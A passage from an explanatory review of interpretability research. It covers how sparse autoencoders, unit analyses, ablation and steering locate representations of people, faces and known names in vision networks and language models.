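| Parallel stripes | (0, 1) | 4.5 |

With k = 1, only the hand feature stays active. The decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

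The other two features could have rebuilt the patch perfectly, as 3 × skin + 4.5 × stripes. The loss for that description is 7.5λ, while the loss for the hand description is 0.09 + 5.4λ. At λ = 0.1 the hand description has the lower loss (0.63 against 0.75), but at λ = 0.01 the skin and stripes description does (0.075 against 0.144). Whether the autoencoder describes this patch as a hand or as striped skin therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

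The names in the table are also a convenience. Training produces only directions, and someone has to name them afterwards, as with NMF's components.

Fel and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, and its output accounted for more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. Ordinary SAEs tend to produce different dictionaries when retrained on the same data. To limit this, the team required each direction to be a weighted average of activations that DINOv2 produces.

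### Foreheads, limbs and shirts

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is probably the largest effort to name such features by hand. The researchers trained top-k SAEs on the layers of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained with labels. They inspected 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, using the photographs, patches and ImageNet class that activated each feature most. The features progressed from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones, much as single units did in Network Dissection. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of animals that looked quite different from one another.

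In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found features that follow the outlines of limbs, as well as one feature for white shirts and another for black shirts, which have nearly opposite directions. The shirt features presumably activate mostly on people, but they represent clothing.

The names given to limb features can be too narrow. The 50 features that mattered most for dividing a picture into regions all followed the edges of things, including animals' ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Someone who saw one of these features only in photographs of people might call it "arm".

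An activation map can also mislead in the opposite way. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active over much of the photograph except on the animal. The activation disappeared when the team removed the animal, so the feature depended on the animal despite being active only outside it. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. If DINOv2 has one for people, the photograph of the woman with the bicycle might activate it on the bicycle and the street, and a researcher who looked only at the active patches would not connect it with her.

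None of these examples is a feature for human faces, hands or bodies. ImageNet contains many people, so a dictionary of 32,000 features could well include such features, but that is a guess. Running a localizer on the SAE's features instead of on the network's units could test this guess.

Fel and colleagues also doubt that directions alone can describe how the model represents concepts. The directions in their dictionary were more alike than random ones would be, and the vectors for the patches of one image formed a smooth, connected set. They suggest that a patch's vector may combine several mixtures of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. "Person" might then correspond to a region around some typical people, and an SAE might need many features to cover it.

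### One feature for people, or many?

The number of features for people also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways features and concepts can fail to match. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features. In feature absorption, a general feature remains but doesn't activate in some cases that more specific features cover.

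The arithmetic of the hand patch also shows how absorption can happen. Let (1, 0) now stand for "person", (0, 1) for "football pitch" and (0.6, 0.8) for "footballer". A small dictionary may have no room for a "footballer" feature, so it represents a footballer as a person plus a pitch. A larger dictionary can use the "footballer" feature alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "person" feature is then zero for a photograph of a footballer, and anyone using that feature to find people will miss the footballers.

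Klotz and colleagues measure how well a feature matches a label with the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of the photographs activating the feature that have the label) and recall (R, the share of the labelled photographs that activate it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose that a collection has 1,000 photographs of people and, for simplicity, that the features below are active only in photographs that contain a person. All the numbers are invented.

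| Dictionary | Features counted as "person" | People found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | General person feature | 900 | 0.95 |
| Large | General person feature | 500 | 0.67 |
| Large | The same, plus footballers | 700 | 0.82 |
| Large | The same, plus close-up faces | 850 | 0.92 |
| Large | The same, plus hands | 950 | 0.97 |

The larger dictionary looks worse if the researcher accepts only one feature per concept, although its features together find more people. Klotz and colleagues therefore combined features into small groups. Their method picks the feature that best matches the label, sets aside the photographs it covers, and picks the best match for the rest. It stops when another feature no longer improves F1 or when the group reaches a limit, usually three features. In this example, a limit of three would leave out the feature for hands.

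One experiment allowed up to 20 features per attribute in an SAE trained on CLIP's activations for photographs of birds. Half of the 312 labelled attributes, such as the colour of a part or the shape of a bill, needed no more than five features, and very few needed more than ten. A count of "person features" therefore means little without the dictionary's size, its sparsity setting and the matching rule.

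A single feature may also cover two things that usually appear together, which is called feature composition. Faces and bodies are obvious candidates, for the same reason that NMF needs only one component for a table of whole people.

A Matryoshka SAE might preserve a general person feature. It nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and training requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations by themselves. A small inner dictionary has few features, so they have to be general, while the larger dictionaries can add features for specific things such as footballers and hands.

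### Erasing the person from the photograph

To test real dictionaries, Klotz and colleagues trained four SAE designs on CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 features. They used one vector for the whole picture instead of one per patch, so their features could indicate whether a photograph contained a person but not where. Besides the birds, they used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, including people.

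Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did, which is consistent with SAEs splitting one concept across several features. A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On COCO, the adjusted score generally rose with dictionary size, then levelled off.

A feature can still match a label well by responding to something that often appears with the labeled object. In one SAE with 2,048 features, the four photographs that most activated the feature matching "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. A feature for tennis players could match the label "person" in the same way.

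The team used an image generator to erase one kind of object from each photograph, leaving the rest alone. People checked the results and kept 2,534 pairs of original and edited photographs. A matched group of features scores 1 if at least one of them was active before the removal and none is active afterwards. It scores −1 if the reverse happens and 0 if nothing changes. If the person features switched off in 70 of 100 pairs and switched on in 5, their average would be 0.65. A feature for tennis courts would stay active after the player was removed, so it would score 0.

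For CLIP, scores on this test rose as dictionaries grew to about 512 to 1,024 features, then fell for three of the four designs, even though the match with the labels held steady or improved. The Matryoshka SAE kept improving until 2,048 features, but its scores were lower overall, so nesting the dictionaries did not solve the problem. For DINOv2, the decline was mild. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for their test but may not apply to SAEs trained on patches, where each photograph produces hundreds of vectors.

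People were the kind of object erased most often, but the published scores average over all kinds, so they don't show whether features for people switched off more or less reliably than features for umbrellas. The bird results suggest two problems that could also affect body parts. A group of features matched to orange upper parts also responded to birds that were orange underneath, and a group matched to purple underparts, which are rare, failed to pick out any. A supervised linear probe also did much better on the birds than the SAE features did, so the vectors contained information that the dictionaries did not isolate.

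### Predicting a feature from its description

Concept labels can't test a feature that nobody thought to label. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead tested whether a written description of a feature predicts its activations. (The hypothesis in the title is that a network's activations are sums of a few nearly independent directions, each with a meaning people can understand.)

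A captioning model described every square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over each photograph. To describe a feature, a language model read the captions and the feature's activations for five photographs that strongly activated it. The language model then used its description to predict the feature's activations for five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

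The team trained three SAE designs on patches from three vision networks and three photograph collections, a total of 27 combinations. The table averages the team's published results for each design.

| Design | Share of features active | R² of the rebuilt activations | Description score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a penalty | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| Top-k | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
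| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three designs rebuilt the activations about equally well, but their description scores differed by a factor of four. Matching pursuit ranked first on description score but last on the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced to measure how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. Across all 27 combinations, neither score correlated strongly with the other or with the standard technical measures. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these SAEs look better by choosing the measure.

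Still, these SAEs are a poor guide to what the method can do. The plain ones were barely sparse, with about half of their features active at a time, compared with about 8 in 32,000 for Fel and colleagues. The training sets were also small, with at most about 20,000 photographs. Chiaburu and colleagues report monosemanticity scores of 0.0004 to 0.106 for their own patch-level SAEs, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the SAEs that Pach's team trained on whole-picture vectors.

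The description score also has problems, which the paper acknowledges. Captions lose information, so a low score may reflect a bad caption rather than a confusing feature. This could matter a lot for features that respond to people, because the captioning model was instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours. It might describe a square showing part of a hand as "smooth, beige, curved", which would make a good hand feature look like a vague feature for beige things.

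Evidence that the score reflects human judgement is limited. The team gave 16 people the same task for two features, which they recognised as branches and water. Over 14 photographs, the people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval excludes zero but includes weak correlations. The score does depend on the captions, since shuffling them in one of the set-ups reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero.

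### Dictionaries with random directions

A more basic worry is that a dictionary might produce convincing features without having found anything in the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data where the right answer was known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them together. They then tested whether four SAE designs could recover the directions.

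When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from among the most common. The top-k design recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when every direction was equally common. If real dictionaries behave this way, they are much more likely to recover a feature for people in general than one for a rare pose or a particular stranger. However, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, whereas faces and hands often appear together.

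The team then compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on two language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE trains. In a "soft-frozen" one, the directions may move, but their similarity to the starting values must stay at least 0.8, where 1 means no change.

The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the trained ones. They accounted for 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs. Descriptions of their features predicted which passages would activate them with 87% accuracy, compared with 90%. In an editing test, which changes one fact by altering feature activations, they scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Plenty of a soft-frozen SAE's features would make sense to a reader, such as one for words about kindness.

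These directions aren't really random, though, because training could still change them a lot. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every target is close to right angles. The fully frozen decoder is a fairer test of randomness, and it did clearly worse in two respects, accounting for 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing.

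It and a trained SAE both reached 70% accuracy on a third test, which looks for the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Gemma's dictionaries had 73,728 features, and with that many, some will match almost any distinction by chance. The best "person" feature found by searching a vision SAE could also be a chance match.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Defenders of SAEs can point to a blind comparison in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which raters judged whether SAE features and ordinary units had clear meanings, without knowing which was which. The features did better in every layer, both with the researchers and with 16 people from outside the field. This result is useful to set against Cammarata's claim that units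 are already clean, because his evidence came from other kinds of network. But the study compared features only with units, and a soft-frozen dictionary might have beaten the units too.

The test that erases objects answers the objection better. When Klotz and colleagues repeated it with an untrained SAE and with random activations, the scores fell almost to zero, while trained SAEs scored well above zero. (The average monosemanticity score barely changed, although its designers meant it for single features, not whole dictionaries.) But a completely untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than a soft-frozen one, so the comparison answers only part of the objection. Researchers could run the same test on a soft-frozen SAE and separately score the photographs from which a person disappears.

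## Where do networks represent particular individuals?

A feature that switches off when an image generator erases a person from a photograph depends on somebody being there, but it might respond to everybody. Recognising a particular person takes more, and can mean either matching images of them or supplying facts about them. A network can match a photograph of a woman with other photographs of her and with nobody else's, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner, without any facts about her. A language model may be able to supply facts such as her job and birthplace even if it was trained only on text.

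### Units that respond differently to different people

In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) looked for units that distinguish individuals in a version of VGG-16 (a 16-layer image network) trained to recognise faces. They ran it on ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. For each unit, they used an analysis of variance to compare how much activations differed between people with how much they differed among photographs of the same person. They classed a unit as identity-selective if p < 0.01.

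This test is lenient. With 50 groups of ten, differences between people would account for about 10% of a unit's variation by chance, and a unit passes at about 15%. Even the earliest layers had many identity-selective units. The researchers suggest that simple properties such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up are enough to distinguish some celebrities.

Under a second rule, a unit "encoded" a person if its average activation for that person was two standard deviations above the mean for all 50. Units that encoded one person were single-identity units, and units that encoded several were multiple-identity units.

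The team trained classifiers on the identity-selective units' responses to other pictures to test whether the units were useful for faces beyond the original 50. The classifiers could distinguish 50 new celebrities. They also worked, less accurately, for cartoon and two-tone versions of the original photographs, caricatures and upside-down faces, but they could barely distinguish 50 categories of object. Classifiers trained on units that had failed the first test could not distinguish the pictures in any of these sets, even when the team compared equal numbers of units. So the selected units respond to properties that vary from face to face, including the faces of new people.

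The team also removed units by setting them to zero. Removing a random 10% from every convolutional layer did little harm to recognition, and removing 70% or more abolished it. Removing all the single-identity units was about as harmful as removing a random 10%, and removing both kinds was about as harmful as removing a random 30%. Whether these units matter more than others depends on how many there were. If they made up about 30% of the network, they mattered no more than a random set of the same size.

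Many multiple-identity units probably respond to a look that several celebrities happen to share, rather than representing a set of individuals. The researchers arranged the faces on a map that places similar activations close together. In two late layers, 25% and 37% of the multiple-identity units encoded people who were neighbours on this map.

### Identity spread over 512 units

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, doubt that it makes sense to look for identity units. Their network was trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people and represented each face with the activations of 512 units. They tested how well random subsets of these units could identify 3,531 people, drawing 50 subsets of each size.

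| Units used | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The AUC is the probability that the system scores two pictures of the same person as more similar than two pictures of different people, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers' choice of units made little difference.

One possible reason is that the units all carry the same information, but the activations of different units were almost uncorrelated. Instead, each unit separates people in its own way. All 512 passed a much stricter analysis of variance than the one Wang's team used, and identity accounted for 69% of the average unit's variation. (With so many people and only about six pictures of each, chance would give about 16%.)

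The same units also carried information about gender and the angle of the head, though gender and angle each accounted for less than half a percent of the average unit's variation. Using all 512 units, a linear classifier got the gender right for 91% of pictures, and a regression predicted the angle to within 7.4 degrees. Individual units mixed identity, gender and angle together, but principal component analysis separated them. Identity was mostly in the first 150 or so components, gender in roughly the next 50, and angle in later ones.

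Parde and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist who recorded from these units would report cells tuned to particular people, because every unit has high activations for some people and low ones for others. Suppose a unit's averages for 50 people follow a bell curve. On average, about one person will be above the threshold set by the two-standard-deviation rule. The unit would have a 37% chance of counting as a single-identity unit and a 32% chance of counting as a multiple-identity unit, although no one's average is higher than the curve predicts. Its low activations would be just as useful for telling people apart.

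Wang's team found many units that were irrelevant to identity, whereas Parde's team found none. This may be partly because Parde's team studied a different network and examined only the layer that training had optimised for separating people.

In a layer like that one, the best candidate for the woman's "location" is a direction. Parde and colleagues represented each person by the average of the vectors for all pictures of that person, and each average uses all 512 units.

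### How similar are the codes in brains?

Wang and colleagues also showed their 500 photographs to a macaque and to epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They measured how much the responses to each pair of celebrities differed in the network and in the brain, then correlated the two sets of differences. Recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, which handles complex objects, matched the network's intermediate and later layers. Recordings from 667 nerve cells in the patients' amygdala and hippocampus matched the later layers, most closely at the output. Responses differed between celebrities in 76 of those cells, or 11%.

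This measure compares whole populations. It could be high even if no unit behaved like any of the cells, because many different sets of units can produce the same differences between people.

Guo, Ma and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with less familiar faces in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), and the result was less favorable to the networks. They collected 707 four-second clips of strangers' faces. Online workers arranged about 60 clips at a time inside a circle, placing similar faces close together. Other volunteers watched the clips in a scanner. The researchers tested three networks trained on faces and two trained on objects.

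The face networks' late-intermediate layers matched the workers' arrangements almost as well as the workers' agreement with one another allowed. The final layers, which training had optimised for identifying people, did much worse. In an analysis that combined face and object networks, the best layers explained 27.5% of the variation in the arrangements, while the final layers explained only 5.4%, most of it from the object networks. The match with the scans was weak but statistically significant, and was also weaker for the final layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that such networks are a good model of how people process categories such as gender and age, but a poor model of how they tell individuals apart.

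The first half of that conclusion is better supported. The workers had to judge appearance, and their arrangements mostly reflected categories like gender and age. A network that represented only identity would not necessarily place two young women closer together than a young woman and an old man, so it would do badly on this task even if people and networks identified individuals in the same way.

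The scans come closer to testing identity. In the rear face areas, researchers could match, with over 80% accuracy, one group's responses to a clip with another group's responses to the same clip. But both groups saw the same hair, lighting and head movements, so the match might depend on the clip rather than the person. A second clip of each person, filmed on another day, would help to distinguish the two.

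The networks were also less similar to one another in their final layers (correlations of 0.35 to 0.66) than in their middle layers (above 0.7). There may be several good ways to separate thousands of faces, and if so, it would be surprising if the brain's way matched any particular network's.

### Matching one unit to one nerve cell

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, made the more demanding comparison between single units and single cells. Their network, a beta-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), squeezes a picture into a few latent units and then rebuilds the picture from them. For each picture, every latent unit gets an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, and the network rebuilds the picture from values drawn at random from these ranges. Training minimises

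error of the rebuilt picture + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1),

where the sum runs over the latent units. The second term is zero for a unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, which therefore carries no information. Any unit that does carry information adds to the loss, and β sets the price. In practice, a high β tends to produce a few units that each control one kind of variation, such as age or hairstyle. This is called disentangling.

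The team trained the β-VAE on 2,100 greyscale faces and compared it with existing recordings of 159 cells from a face area in two macaques that had viewed the same faces. They predicted each cell's firing rate from a weighted sum of the latent units and scored how concentrated the weights were. The score is high if one latent unit has nearly all the weight and low if many have equal weight. Several cells may match the same latent unit, so "one-to-one match" is slightly too strong.

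The β-VAE scored higher than every rival, including VGG and a hand-built model of faces. It did as well as small groups of the monkeys' own cells used to predict the full set of 159. When the researchers replaced the cells' responses with random mixtures of those responses, the β-VAE's score fell sharply. The result of a population-level comparison would barely have changed, since mixing preserves most of the information. The drop is good evidence that the way the monkeys' cells divide up the variation between faces is not arbitrary.

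However, the match was far from complete. Only around 10% of the cells had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much of their variation as all 50 units of the hand-built model. Higgins and colleagues accept that their few latent units can't describe faces fully, and attribute this to the small training set. The meanings of the units are also uncertain. When 300 people chose from 17 options for what each of 11 units changed in a face, an average of 32% chose the most popular one, compared with 12% expected by chance. For one unit, only 11% did.

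An individual face is represented by a combination of values across these units, not by a single unit. One of the cells varied with gender, for example, and another with the presence of a smile. To show that such a combination can be enough to specify a face, the team predicted 12 latent units from 12 matching cells and had the β-VAE draw the result. It produced recognisable versions of faces that were not among its training pictures. All the faces looked straight at the camera, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code could still be used to identify the same person after she turned her head.

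Parde and colleagues argue that training a network to identify people does not push its units to align with anything meaningful, because any rotated set of axes would separate the people just as well. Training a β-VAE does favour some axes over others, so whether single units are worth inspecting depends partly on how the network was trained.

### CLIP's person units and the brain's concept cells

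All these networks dealt with people only as faces. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported human brain cells that responded to more than a person's face. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a cell in the hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Such cells became known as concept cells.

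*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and pictures of the word "spider". A unit for human faces in the older InceptionV1 responded to photographs but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP's training on captions probably explains the difference, because a photograph and a cartoon of the same politician may share few visual features, but their captions are likely to include the same name.

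Goh and colleagues examined a unit for Donald Trump most closely. They collected about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, and its activation was negative for Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues compare such a unit to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

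A high activation in the Trump unit that Cammarata described is good evidence that a picture has some connection with Trump, but not that he is in it. Writing in a picture can also cause errors. When the team put the word "iPod" all over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. A person's name written on a wall might similarly activate the unit for that person.

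Concept cells can also respond to more than one person. Among the cells that Wang and colleagues recorded in patients, some responded to a single celebrity and others to several. Concept cells are difficult to compare with CLIP units because a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, whereas researchers can test a CLIP unit on a whole image collection. A cell that seems to respond only to Halle Berry might also respond to someone the patient never saw during the recording.

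The vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. CLIP represents them with a combination of units, often including units for related people or things. For example, CLIP had no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the television series *Friends* responded to her. Which people have their own unit varies between versions of the model, and seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a unit in every version they studied. Unless the woman beside the bicycle is famous, we would have to locate her as a direction, if CLIP distinguishes her from other people at all.

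### Known and unknown names in language models

An individual first appears in a language model as a name split into pieces, which can also be part of other names. In "Michael Jordan", "Michael" is also Michael Jackson's first name and "Jordan" is also a country. The model has to combine the pieces before it can retrieve facts about the basketball player.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced this process in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took activations from a question about a known name, inserted them at the same place in a question about an unknown one, and measured how much this restored the right answer. Early layers combined the pieces of the name in the activations at its last piece. Later layers retrieved facts from there and moved them to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. So the place to look for a person in such a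 model is the last piece of the name, in the layers after those that combine the pieces.

The team's main subject was whether the model marks a name as familiar. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that separated the two groups. A feature's score for, say, players was the share of known players that activated it minus the share of unknown players that did. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked them by their lowest score. Here are two invented features:

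| | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Feature B scores higher, although feature A is better for players. A feature that responded only to Michael Jordan would score almost zero, because it would be inactive for nearly all the other known players. The method therefore finds features for familiarity and excludes those for individuals.

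The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, with about 2 billion weights, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". To test whether they affect behaviour, the researchers added a feature's direction, d, to the activations:

a_new = a + αd.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to fabricate an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

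These pushes were about twice the length of the activation vector itself, and a push that large can produce behaviour the model would never show otherwise. A second experiment is more convincing. The team edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic researchers gave a related explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model declines to answer by default, as if every name were unfamiliar, and "known entity" features suppress this refusal for familiar names such as Michael Jordan. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature had the larger effect on refusals, so the refusal mechanism may differ between the two models.

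In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) derive such accounts from a substitute model with 30 million features, which only approximates Claude. They then check the accounts by changing features in Claude itself. For example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

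The review also describes how a familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, may be familiar enough to do this, and the model then gives a made-up answer. A "known" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has any particular fact about a person, and because it responds to so many names, it can't show which person the text is about.

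## What happens when the units or directions are switched off or changed?

Localizers and probes can pick out a unit that has no effect on the network's output. If all the weights from a face unit to the next layer were zero, the network would produce the same labels without it. The most direct way to find out whether a unit or direction matters is to change it and look at the output. Ferrando and colleagues did this when they pushed Gemma towards treating a famous name as unknown.

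### Three ways to change a layer

Ablation of a unit sets its activation to zero, whatever the picture. To remove a direction instead, let h be the layer's activation vector and v the direction, rescaled to length one. Then h · v measures how far the picture lies along the direction, and

h_new = h − (h · v)v

subtracts exactly that amount.

In the invented layer used earlier to explain probes, unit 1 responds mainly to faces from the front, unit 2 responds mainly to profiles, and their sum separates faces from objects. The direction of this sum is v = (1, 1)/√2. A face from the front gives h = (3, 0), so h · v = 3/√2 and (h · v)v = (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting this from h leaves (1.5, −1.5), whose entries sum to zero.

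| Picture | Original | Unit 1 set to zero | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face from the front | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Face in profile | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Half-turned face | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Clock | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Jug | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Lamp | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Without unit 1, the network would miss the face from the front but still detect the profile. Removing the direction makes the sum zero for every picture, so a later layer that relies on the sum can no longer tell any face from any object. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is still 3 for the face from the front and 1 for the clock, so a later layer that used this difference could tell those two apart. Removing a direction therefore may not remove all the information about faces.

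Steering, which Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma, adds more of the direction by replacing h with h + αv. With α = √2, this adds 1 to each unit. The clock becomes (2, 1), and its sum rises from 1 to 3, the same as a face's. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change the answer. To test whether the network needs the direction, researchers remove it instead.

### Switching off the localizer's units

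Prince and colleagues ablated the units that their localizer had found in an AlexNet trained without labels. Because this network doesn't output labels, they first trained a linear classifier on its activations to assign ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Its average accuracy was 61.5%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. They then set the face units in all seven layers to zero and tested again without retraining anything. They did the same for body, scene and word units.

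ImageNet has no label for faces, so any damage could only appear in accuracy on other labels. With the face units switched off, accuracy fell most for several dog breeds and for things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The ten most affected labels lost an average of 53.2 percentage points. When the team switched off the scene units instead, accuracy on those ten labels rose by 2.4 points. The team chose the ten labels using one half of the test pictures and measured the loss on the other half, which avoids the exaggeration that would normally come from picking the ten worst results out of 1,000.

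Switching off the body units most impaired the network's recognition of animals and clothing. This makes sense, since animals have bodies and many photographs of clothes probably show someone wearing them. But no label required the network to recognise a human body, so the test can't show how much the units contribute to that.

The word units show why such names shouldn't be taken too literally. They are named after the localizer's pictures, but the network uses them for something else as well. Without them, it did worst on insects and on objects such as padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect how little writing ImageNet contains, or that thin-lined things like insects may prepare a network to recognise letters.

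Similar dog breeds are easy to confuse, so perhaps any damage to the network would affect dog labels first. To check this, the team switched off as many random units in each layer as there were selective ones. The losses then hardly varied between labels, so dog labels are not especially vulnerable to damage in general.

The team also compared each label's loss in accuracy with how strongly its pictures had activated the units before the ablation. Labels with higher activations tended to lose more, with the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaging −0.57 across the four kinds of unit. The correlation was similar when the team chose face units with the 2:1 rule (−0.61) or switched off only the most selective 1% of units in each layer (−0.54), and it was close to zero for random units.

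This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing for pictures where its activation was already zero, and changes the most for pictures that activated it strongly, so some correlation is almost inevitable. The random control doesn't remove this problem, because the average activation of a random group probably differs little from label to label.

Different ablations harmed different labels. The losses from removing face units and from removing scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation over all pairs of ablations was 0.02. If some labels were just fragile, every ablation should have harmed them.

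The team also switched off the face units in only the first five layers. The sixth layer's response to faces then fell much more than its response to other categories. So the face units in different layers seem to form a connected route through the network, even though the network was not designed to have one.

### A network that has to recognise both faces and objects

A network trained to identify people allows a more direct test. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which later used the same network, describes it as a VGG-16 with one output layer for 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.

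A filter is one kind of unit together with all its copies across the picture. The team switched filters off and ranked them by how much this harmed face recognition and object recognition. The face filters were those that mattered most for recognising faces, and the object filters were those that mattered most for recognising objects. Switching off the face filters harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and switching off the object filters harmed object recognition more.

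Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Some invented accuracies show why both halves matter:

| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 90% |
| Face filters off | 40% | 85% |
| Object filters off | 85% | 45% |

In the third row, the network loses its ability to recognise objects but largely keeps its ability to recognise faces. This rules out another explanation for the first two rows, that telling 1,714 people apart is so delicate a task that any damage ruins it.

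Face recognition suffered, as expected, when Dobs and colleagues removed the filters it depended on most. Object recognition depended on different filters, although the network could have used the same ones for both tasks and was not explicitly trained to divide them. The team also found that networks separate other visual categories, to varying degrees.

One possible reason is that the two tasks need different information. Prince and colleagues cite other work by Dobs's group in which networks trained only on objects failed to tell individual faces apart. However, the face and object pictures came from different collections, so some filters may have specialised in one style of photograph. The object pictures also contained some faces because many included people, although none had the label "face".

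### Selective filters and important filters

A localizer would probably have chosen different filters. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, ran the fLoc pictures through the same network and scored its filters with four measures of face selectivity, including d′ and a t test. They compared the scores for the last convolutional layer with the ranking from ablation. An index based on the 2:1 rule matched the ranking best, with a correlation of only −0.29. The sign is probably negative because rank 1 means the most important filter. At that correlation, selectivity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how much the filters matter for recognising faces.

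In another test, Lado and Dobs took 96 filters chosen by each of the four measures and trained classifiers to distinguish 100 people from the filters' activations. Accuracy was very similar across the measures. The selective filters evidently carry information about identity, but the network's own answer may depend more on other filters.

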